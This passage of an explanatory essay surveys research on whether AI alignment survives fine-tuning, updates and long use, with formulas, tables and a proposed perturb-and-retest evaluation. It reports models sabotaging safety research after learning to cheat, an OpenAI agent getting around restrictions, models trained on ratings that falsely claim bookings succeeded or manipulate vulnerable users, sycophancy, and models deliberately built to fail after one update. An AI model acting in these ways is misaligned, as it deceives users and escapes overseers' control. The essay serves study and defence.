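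This repair worked far better than mixing. It removed nearly all of the fault, including most of the part that ordinary questions don't reveal. Whether the remainder matters depends on how many people use the model. Evans points out that a fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing would still affect many people if a billion used the system.

The third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour appropriate, so that the model can learn the behaviour without becoming worse in general. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction to be "a malicious, evil assistant", it behaved better on the ordinary questions. But harmless instructions, such as one to be as truth-seeking as possible, brought the misalignment back, though they had no such effect on the original model.

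Inoculation worked better when the model learned from its own responses, as it does in reinforcement learning. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false trivia answers. When the test repeated the training instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. With two differently worded instructions, the model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers.

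One of the 2025 comparisons was also less reassuring than it had seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, then phrased the test questions as similar classroom requests. They found that 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

These results are a small example of Gillen's worry that testing and fixing removes only the faults that tests reveal. However, Dubiński and colleagues found the triggers because they knew what was in the training data. A company also knows its own data and can write test questions that resemble it, at least after it suspects which part is bad.

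Some evidence comes from more realistic training. Evans described an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers also found that further training with human feedback left the model misaligned in some contexts.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

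If the effects of a little bad data can spread so widely, the effects of good data might spread too, and perhaps last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested one version of this idea. *Midtraining* is a stage between pre-training and post-training. Earlier in 2026, Tice and colleagues found that models behaved worse after training on documents about misaligned AI, and suggested that documents about aligned AI might make them behave better.

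OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained the first on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens (words or pieces of words), in which fictional AI systems choose an aligned action. It trained the second on the same number of documents in which the systems choose a misaligned action. The third was trained on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents.

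On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The two models trained on documents scored about the same on five of the seven tests of open conversation, which covered deception and blackmail among other things. On the other two, the model trained on aligned documents did better on blackmail, and the one trained on *misaligned* documents did better on concern for people's long-term well-being. When the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

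Reinforcement learning probably erased some of the documents' effect, and the effect probably also failed to extend fully to situations so unlike the documents. OpenAI reports that the harm from misaligned documents tended to disappear during post-training, and that outside the multiple-choice questions, additional reinforcement learning had a larger effect than which documents a model had read. This suggests that post-training limits both the harm from bad documents and the benefit from good ones.

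The study used one collection of fictional stories and one model, and OpenAI calls the results preliminary. Training on examples of a model behaving well might have a longer-lasting effect than training on stories about other systems behaving well. OpenAI also hadn't checked whether the documents made its models better at recognising tests, which could raise their scores without making them more aligned.

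### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that later training easily undoes alignment because developers use far less data to align a model than to pre-train it. When later training disturbs the model, it tends to move back towards its pre-training behaviour, which they call *elasticity*.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way to compress text. Text the model gives probability *p* can be stored in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a passage with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. A model that predicts a set of texts well therefore also compresses it well. They consider a large set of pre-training data, a small set of alignment data and an even smaller set of new data. As the new set grows, the model compresses both older sets less well. Compression worsens faster for the alignment data than for the pre-training data, roughly in proportion to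 how much larger the pre-training set is. If the pre-training set is 1,000 times as large, compression of the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast, up to a constant factor.

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring stretches further. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which adopts the theory, adds that more thorough alignment moves a model further from its pre-trained state and so strengthens the pull back toward it.

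The proof assumes that the model fits all three sets together, but developers train on them one after another, and the order can matter a lot. For instance, mixing insecure code with good conversations had a very different result from training on the code first and the conversations afterwards. The proof also assumes a particular distribution of probabilities in the data, and Ji and colleagues call this assumption its main theoretical limitation.

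To test the theory, the researchers trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe conversations, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe conversations started out safer but ended up less safe. Their safety scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Among Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was steeper in the larger models. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training.

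These results fit the theory but don't establish that models tend to revert towards their pre-trained behaviour, because the second stage taught the models to be unsafe. A model with no elasticity would also have become less safe.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. The training loss was lower when later versions were trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two directions used different answers, and the loss may have been lower only because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

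If elasticity is real, aligned models tend to return to how they behaved before somebody corrected them, rather than to the corrected behavior. The assistant that kept going back to beef did the same.

### What changes the alignment score

Huang and colleagues tested the theory further and worked out the formula behind the driving and rebound forces. Their *alignment score* *S* is the probability that the model gives an aligned response, averaged over a set of prompts. If a judge accepts 930 of 1,000 responses to harmful requests as safe, the estimate of *S* is 0.93.

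The formula is easiest to follow for one prompt with a one-word answer, when training on one answer directly affects only that answer. A small training step raises the model's internal score for each answer if the new data contain it more often than the model would give it, and lowers the score if the data contain it less often. The alignment score then changes by about

η·*S*(1 − *S*)·[*D* − *S*·*C*₊ + (1 − *S*)·*C*₋],

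where η is the step size. *D* is the driving force, which measures how much more the new data overlap with the model's aligned answers than with its non-aligned ones. *C*₊ is the chance that two aligned answers drawn from the model are identical, and *C*₋ is the same chance for two non-aligned answers. The two terms that contain them make up the rebound force. The factor *S*(1 − *S*) is largest at *S* = 0.5, so the score moves most easily when the model is undecided.

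Suppose *S* is 0.9, the new data favour neither kind of answer (*D* = 0), and the model has ten equally likely non-aligned answers (*C*₋ = 0.1). If it also has ten equally likely ways to refuse, *C*₊ is 0.1 and the bracket equals −0.08. If it always refuses in the same words, *C*₊ is 1 and the bracket equals −0.89, so its alignment falls about eleven times as fast as in the first case, despite the same score and training.

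With *D* = 0, the rebound force vanishes when *S*·*C*₊ = (1 − *S*)·*C*₋. If aligned and non-aligned answers are equally varied, this happens at *S* = 0.5, and the force pulls higher scores down and lower scores up. In this simple case, the resting point depends on how repetitive the model's answers are, not on what people want or directly on how the model behaved after pre-training.

For longer responses, Huang and colleagues add up the effects over every word or piece of a word, with early ones carrying more weight. They also include a *kernel*, which measures how much training on one piece of text affects the model's predictions for another. They assume the kernel's overall pattern stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, and derive the two forces only for supervised fine-tuning. Nobody can measure the forces directly in a large model, so their experiments test only whether models change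 as the formula suggests.

One prediction is that safety training with repetitive refusals is easily undone by further training. To test this, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to refuse harmful requests using one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, ordinary refusals written by another model, or refusals in ten different styles. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or Alpaca's general instructions. Among models that started with the same safety score, those with less varied refusals lost their safety faster in both cases.

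The Alpaca result is the better evidence for a rebound, because those instructions didn't teach the models to be unsafe. But Huang and colleagues had trained every model on Alpaca before the safety training, so the supposedly unrelated data partly repeated an earlier stage of training.

Ji and colleagues found that models with more safety training lost it faster, whereas Huang and colleagues found that models quickly returned to their starting score however long the safety training had lasted. Huang's group found the same for models trained on harmful advice, which soon behaved well again when trained on good advice.

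### Faster relearning

The most useful finding in *Alignment Dynamics* is that models that had lost their alignment relearned it faster than they had first learned it, and those with a longer first stage of training relearned it fastest. Huang and colleagues trained each model on safe answers for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on unsafe ones until its safety score was within half a percentage point of its starting level, and then on safe ones again. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews and with harmful advice.

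The first stage had therefore left something that the safety score didn't show. To look for it, they measured the probability Gemma 2 2B gave to the safe answers after the second stage. In one run, a model with 1,024 steps of safety training gave each token an average log-probability of −1.041, compared with −1.376 for a model with none. The safety-trained model thus made a typical token about 1.4 times as probable and a typical 20-token answer about 800 times as probable, yet the two models behaved equally unsafely. Elasticity alone doesn't explain the difference in probability, because a model that had gone back to its pre-training behaviour would have kept no trace of the first stage.

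Some of what remained may have been the style of the safe answers. Another model, Qwen3 8B, wrote them all, so the first stage also taught its phrasing. A model that had already learned this phrasing would relearn faster. Researchers could check this by training some models in the first stage on Qwen's answers about harmless subjects such as cooking.

The model also had help in relearning safe behaviour. In the third stage, somebody had to notice that it had become unsafe, collect safe answers and train it on them. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it would have become safe again otherwise. In feedback-control terms, earlier alignment increased the share of the error that each correction removed. The finding therefore supports the view that people can maintain alignment from outside, and makes that look easier, but it doesn't show that alignment maintains itself.

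Models also relearn harmful behaviour faster if they have learned it before, even after someone has repaired them and their test scores have returned to normal. Huang and colleagues therefore advise against judging alignment by behaviour alone.

### Why outputs don't reveal the effect of an update

Bakman and colleagues prove a stronger version of this warning in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. They start from a list of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a prompt and a response the model must not give to it. Static alignment, as before, means giving none of the forbidden responses. In the proof, post-update alignment means still giving none of them after one training step of any size on a given set of new data. This requirement is minimal in covering only one step, since real fine-tuning takes many, but it is also strict because it includes steps larger than any developer would use.

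In a *black-box* test, the tester sends prompts to a model and reads the responses but can't see or change its weights. Bakman and colleagues prove that no black-box test can establish that a model will be aligned after an update, even with unlimited prompts.

This is because different weights can produce the same outputs but respond differently to training. For example, the toy model of menu prices described earlier has the form *f*(*x*) = *a*·*b*·*x*. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same outputs as weights of 10 and 0.1, so before a training step, no one could tell the two models apart by questioning them. But a small step changes the product *a*·*b* in proportion to *a*² + *b*², which is 2 for the first model and 100.01 for the second, so the second changes about 50 times as much.

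Large models have far more weights than this one, and therefore many more weight settings that produce the same outputs. Bakman and colleagues prove that, with some of these settings, one training step on harmless data leads to a forbidden response. They also prove that the number of forbidden responses that can be hidden in a model this way grows in proportion to the number of spare weights.

The proof applies to a simplified network in which only the last two layers change during the update, both are linear, and the loss is the squared error. The new data must contain something the model doesn't already predict perfectly, and must be at least slightly related to the forbidden prompt in the network's internal representation. These conditions are mild. Bakman and colleagues expect the result to hold for many other losses.

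They also built such models by training Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to behave well before an update and badly after it. The table shows how often the Llama model responded safely to the harmful requests in AdvBench before and after one training step.

| Data for the one training step | Safe responses, ordinary model | Safe responses, fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The 32 harmless examples used to prepare the fragile model | 97.3% | 8.5% |
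| Other examples from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Instructions from a different collection | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| Mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

After a step on the original 32 examples, another fragile Llama model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6%, and a third model revealed all the private information in a test it had previously passed. The preparation failed when the step size was only a tenth as large, because the resulting models either behaved badly from the start or didn't become worse after the update.

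### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that fragile models exist among those that pass a test, but not that ordinary training often produces them. Bakman and colleagues say they don't know whether it does. A single training step changed the ordinary models they tested only a little, which suggests that extreme fragility is uncommon. The largest fall was in Mistral 7B, whose share of safe responses to AdvBench dropped from 85.2% to 78.6% after a step on mathematics problems. But companies fine-tune models for many steps. Bakman and colleagues also cite a study in which training too hard on as few as ten harmless examples removed a model's safeguards.

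The result matters more when the tester doesn't trust the model's maker. A company that downloads open weights from an unknown supplier can't rule out that someone deliberately made them fail after an update. A developer testing its own model has less reason to fear this, though it could still have accidentally made the model fragile in a milder way.

A developer has the weights, so it can also train a copy of the model and see what happens, which the theorem's black-box tester isn't allowed to do. Outsiders can sometimes do this without the weights. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service and then questioned the result.

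Testers with access to a model's internals may be able to predict some damage before it happens. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity as they processed the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. From this activity, the researchers could predict detailed alignment scores after the fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions, which may help to explain why the damage spreads. But such a predictor has to be trained on models that have already been damaged, and it may not work for kinds of update missing from its training data.

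### Updating copies before release

The most direct way to find out how a model responds to an update is *perturb-and-retest* evaluation, in which testers change copies of the model in known ways and repeat their tests on each copy. Suppose a company plans to retrain its household assistant every month and let shops fine-tune it. Before releasing the assistant, the company could run the evaluation as follows.

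1. Test the unchanged model twice with the same questions, to see how much its scores vary by chance.
2. Give separate copies different updates. These should include harmless data on unrelated subjects, the kind of data that shops are likely to use, data with a few subtly bad examples, and a correction that the company would want the assistant to accept.
3. Test each copy after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 training steps, and repeat each update with several random seeds.
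4. Use the original questions and also versions that share a format, wording or subject with the new data.
5. Train some of the damaged copies on neutral data and others on aligned examples, and test them again.

Four updates with three seeds each need only twelve training runs, because the model can be tested at the smaller numbers of steps partway through the longest runs. The company should also test a model that it knows will fail, like the fragile Llama. If that model passes, the updates are too few or too similar.

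The results would show what kind of problem the assistant has. If it behaves worse after a few training steps on unrelated data, its alignment is fragile in the way Bakman and colleagues describe. If it fails only on questions that resemble the new data, it is conditionally misaligned. If a damaged copy improves after training on neutral data, while an undamaged copy given the same data doesn't change, the damaged copy has partly recovered without being taught the right answers. If it improves only after training on aligned examples, it has relearned the aligned behavior. If the correction has no effect, the assistant may be stable in a way the company doesn't want.

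The tests have to be large enough to detect realistic changes. The company needs about 1,500 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 95% safe responses. If a fault appears in only 0.41% of responses, as it still did in the repaired GPT-4o, about 730 responses give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but only if the questions contain the cue that triggers it.

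A good result applies only to updates like those tested. A company that tested only updates on mathematics problems would have approved the fragile Llama. If the company picks 20 updates at random from the kinds it expects and the assistant passes all of them, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of such updates would cause a failure. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 updates without a failure. Even then, the result gives no protection against somebody who searches for an update that causes a failure. It also stops applying once the assistant is retrained, because the new weights may respond differently to the next update.

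## Whether alignment lasts through long use

An assistant that passes every test after an update may still behave differently on the fortieth message of a conversation than on the first. Stored notes and the ratings developers train on can also carry the effects of use into later conversations.

### Single messages and whole conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT may direct a distressed user to a helpline at first but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI didn't say how often this happens.

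A few months later Anthropic published figures for its Claude models. The table shows how often the models responded appropriately in tests about suicide and self-harm.

| Model | Single messages showing clear risk | Conversations of several turns | Continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

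Opus 4.1 scored only 1.4 points below its successor, Opus 4.5, on single messages, but 30 points below it in longer conversations. Testing only single messages would have made the two models look nearly equal, like the two assistants in the opening example. The two tests used different cases, though, so the drop from the first column to the second doesn't measure drift.

OpenAI has since reported progress. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI said that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI graded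 its own models on deliberately difficult cases, so these figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The gains came from OpenAI correcting its models, and they don't show that a model recovers by itself.

### What draws a model out of its usual role

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's internal state changes during a conversation. The researchers asked three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 characters, including a jester, a ghost and a lawyer. They recorded the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and subtracted the average for responses given fully in character from the average for ordinary responses. The result is a direction they call the *Assistant Axis*. A response's position along it measures how close the model is to its usual role as an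 assistant.

Next, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual role when helping with programming or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

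A model can move away from its usual role without becoming misaligned. A model playing an angel is about as far from that role as one playing a demon, but it complies with fewer harmful requests. In another test, models that were further from their usual role after one turn tended to give more harmful answers on the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models close to their usual role rarely gave harmful answers.

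The text of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next response fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on that message and much less on its previous position. In the earlier model of drift, little of the error would then carry over, so a change of subject should bring the AI system back.

This conclusion is less certain than it looks because messages within a conversation tend to resemble each other, so the latest message also contains information about earlier ones. Researchers could separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation by sending the same message after different conversations. Users also respond to the model, so a distressed person who gets an intense reply may write something more intense, and the model may then do the same. Drift could build up through this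 exchange even if the model had no tendency to continue it on its own.

In one of their conversations, the model partly recovered, but only with the help of the user's ordinary questions. The user told Qwen 3 32B to play a dealer in inside information, and it began to help with unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and over several turns the model's position on the axis returned to its normal range. It refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, whereas it had consistently complied before. Without a role to play, the tested models gave harmful answers to only 0.5% to 4.5% of such requests, so the model's position on the axis may overstate how far its behaviour recovered.

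Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with *activation capping*. If *h* is the model's activation at some layer, *v* the direction of the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1) and τ a chosen threshold, the software replaces *h* with

*h* − *v*·min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along the axis. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the software moves it up to 5. If the position is 6, nothing changes. In the earlier model, this is a wall and not a pull towards the target.

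Capping reduced harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The tests did not cover creative writing, where a user may want the model to leave its usual role. In conversations where an uncapped model had encouraged a user's delusions or isolation, the capped version was more measured and pointed the user towards other people. But the researchers replayed the same user messages each time, so we don't know how a user would have reacted to the capped model's replies. They also did not measure whether anybody's preferences changed, since language models played most of the users. The tested models were smaller than leading commercial ones and did not reason before answering.

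### Recovering from a wrong turn

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested recovery directly, though of task performance, not values. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems and split each into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long it takes him to have 60. A model that hasn't been told about the melting may answer three hours. When it is told that 8 snowballs melt every hour, it should change its answer to five.

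The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they got an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they got it all at once. When they got all the pieces in one message, their scores fell by only about 5%, so splitting up the instructions hadn't lost much information. In the conversations, the models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early and then rely on it too heavily. They had all the information they needed by the end, and a conversation counted as a success if any of their answers was correct. A model that could abandon its earlier answer and start again should therefore have scored about as well as it did with a single message.

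Much of the loss came from inconsistency. Models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended heavily on chance. On a typical task, a model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled.

The user could help by repeating the instructions, but only up to a point.

| How the user gave the instructions | GPT-4o's average score |
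|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 76.6 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. Giving the model the same pieces in one message in a new conversation recovered nearly all of it, probably because the new conversation contained none of the model's earlier mistakes. When an assistant has gone wrong, starting a new conversation may therefore work better than arguing with it.

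The problem appeared in conversations of only two turns and didn't become much worse when the researchers split instructions into as many as eight pieces. This looks more like one early mistake that the model fails to correct than errors that compound steadily.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models have the necessary ability but misunderstand what users intend. They report that a method based on this idea considerably reduced the loss in performance. If they are right, developers might prevent many mistakes by getting models to find out more before answering, though this wouldn't necessarily teach models to recover from the mistakes they still make.

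The last column of Anthropic's table comes closer to testing whether a model can recover its values. Anthropic gave a newer model a real user's conversation with an older Claude model, presented the earlier replies as the newer model's own, and asked it to continue. The older model had handled some of these conversations badly. Although a bad start is hard to abandon, as with the unsafe reasoning described earlier, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time.

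The same method gave much worse results for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet in simulated conversations with dozens of exchanges, all three had scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy. Opus 4.5 apparently seldom starts to flatter, but usually continues if the conversation already contains flattery. This comparison is uncertain because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations, not just those with bad replies, so some may have needed little correction.

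An assistant that rarely departs from alignment can lose that advantage if it also rarely returns. In the model of the two assistants, the long-run chance of being aligned is the chance of returning divided by the sum of the chances of returning and departing. An assistant that starts flattering with probability 1% per turn and stops with probability 10% would be free of flattery about 91% of the time. One that starts three times as often but stops with probability 37% would be free of it about 92% of the time. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushing back, which users sometimes found excessive. Developers can therefore train models to return to alignment, but this may make them less pleasant to use.

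### What memory carries over

If an assistant stores notes between conversations, problems from one conversation can carry over into the next. OpenAI has said that in some cases users' stored memories made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

Memory can also cause drift without flattery. Suppose a household likes salmon and lentils equally, and its assistant starts with one note about each. Every week the assistant picks a note at random, plans that dish and stores another note about it. After a year, every mix of notes from almost all salmon to almost all lentils is equally likely. For about one household in five, more than 90% of the notes will be about the same dish, although nobody's tastes have changed.

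Nothing corrects the mix, because the assistant treats its own choices as evidence of what the household wants. If it had started with ten notes about each dish, such a lopsided result would be extremely rare. The assistant could also record who chose each dish and learn only from the household's choices. But if the household comes to prefer whatever it eats most, even the household's choices will depend on which dishes the assistant happened to choose early on.

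Memory can also help maintain alignment. OpenAI now uses *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT consults only when they bear on a serious risk. A request that looks harmless by itself may look different if the user said the day before that they intended to hurt somebody. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, its updates improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm.

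The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false summary could lead the assistant to treat an innocent user as suspicious in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the summaries for only a limited time, which limits how long such a mistake can last. This correction comes from outside the assistant, since OpenAI decides what information the assistant keeps and for how long.

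These tests evaluate what a model does with information from earlier conversations, but they don't follow an assistant as its notes accumulate. Kirk and colleagues expect memory to deepen people's relationships with assistants. If it does, notes and users' wishes could influence each other over months, and a test of a few linked conversations would be too short to detect this.

### Staying within limits on long tasks

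A long task gives an agent more opportunities to do something unwanted. If it oversteps its instructions on 0.1% of its actions, the chance that it does so at least once is about 2% in a task of 20 actions and 63% in a task of 1,000. This increase doesn't require drift, because the agent is no more likely to overstep on the last action than on the first. If it gradually loses track of its instructions, the risk per action also rises.

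*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to work for very long periods without help. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes found ways around restrictions during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this behaviour. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as tasks went on.

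OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to write new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and says this kept the model aligned through longer tasks. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions, because each step can seem acceptable even when the outcome is not. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to check it.

OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account in July 2026.

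In this case people noticed and corrected the problem. The model didn't recover on its own, and OpenAI doesn't say whether users' preferences changed. The training to remember instructions is the most encouraging part for second-order alignment, since it makes the model itself less likely to drift during a task. But OpenAI doesn't report how the rate of unwanted actions changed with task length, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from less drift, from fewer violations at every stage, or from monitoring.

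### Training on users' ratings

Users also affect later versions of an assistant when developers train on their ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the possible effects of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training. In each round, simulated users approved or disapproved of the model's responses, and the researchers then trained the model on these judgements.

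In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and reacted badly when told about it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

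The researchers designed the simulated users to reward such behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users would. So they also trained a model with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and treated everyone else properly. A tester who tried the model with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of missing the vulnerable group.

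Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harm, but it improved scores on safety tests, which could mislead developers. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The models didn't recover during training, because the ratings kept rewarding the harmful behaviour.

Six months after this paper, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened.

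1. OpenAI combined several changes in one update, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.
2. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together, OpenAI believes, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.
3. The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
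4. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI gave more weight to the test scores and the users' reactions, and decided to release it.
5. The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Over the weekend OpenAI monitored how people were using the model and what they said about it. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.
6. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

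Changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. Suppose the old training reward scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, and three changes each move the comparison 0.4 points in favour of flattery. Any one change leaves the frank reply 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.2, so training will favour it.

People had to correct the model, and they did so within days largely because OpenAI still had the earlier version and could restore it. Users' reactions had helped cause the fault and get it past the tests, but they also helped reveal it after release. A user who likes one flattering answer may tire of flattery after many. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If flattery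 had made users want more of it, their later ratings might never have revealed the problem.

OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence on whether users' preferences changed, and the preferences would have had little time to change because the update was in use for only a few days. Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions.

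### What users' ratings miss

More recent data suggest that the conflict between immediate approval and lasting benefit goes beyond one update. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the assistant might lead people to believe something false, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

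Users gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk more thumbs-up ratings than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes chose the riskier response. Training on user ratings or on the preference model's choices could therefore preserve the problem or make it worse.

Among conversations that users rated, those with at least a moderate risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models may have changed, but so may people's trust in them, or the kind of person who gives ratings.

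The study found that some people had sent messages written by Claude and later regretted it, saying the words weren't really theirs. Their regret suggests that they had acted against values they still held. Someone whose values had changed to match the assistant's advice would have no reason to complain, so conversation records are likely to miss the people the assistant influenced most.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. This doesn't prove that pushback caused the sycophancy, since people may push back more on subjects where Claude is already inclined to be sycophantic.

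Anthropic then trained new models on practice conversations it had created to imitate the ways users push back. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and also improved on other subjects. Anthropic notes that much else had changed between the two models, so it can't say how much this training contributed. It also can't tell from users' conversations whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked otherwise.

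### Following the same people for a year

The studies of conversations and memory cover at most a few linked conversations. Sharma and colleagues cover a year, but they compare conversations from different times without following the same people. None of these studies measures how one person and one assistant with persistent memory change together.

A better study would follow volunteers for a year, randomly assigned to an assistant that remembers earlier conversations, the same assistant without memory, or no assistant. The developer would have to keep the model's weights fixed so that any change came from use, not retraining. A fourth group could use an assistant with memory that receives the usual updates, which would show what retraining adds.

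Before the study began, the researchers would ask people what they wanted, for example how much they hoped to spend on food and how they liked to make decisions. They would ask again every month, without involving the assistant, and ask for reasons when an answer changed. They would repeat some questions within a few days to estimate how much answers vary by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, they would need about 400 people in each group to complete the study.

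The researchers would also need to test the assistants every month. With each user's permission, they could copy the assistant and its memory and ask every copy the same questions. They could add a false note or a conversation that had gone wrong to some copies, then have simulated users continue with ordinary requests. This would show whether the assistant recovers unaided, after a complaint, or only once the researchers delete the note. The tests would leave the live assistants unchanged, so the false notes would not affect any volunteers.

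The comparison groups would help explain any change in what people want. If food bills rose only among people whose assistants had memory, and those people came to want the higher bills, the assistants would probably have changed what those people wanted. If both changes appeared equally in all the groups, including the one with no assistant, the cause would probably be something else, such as the price of food.
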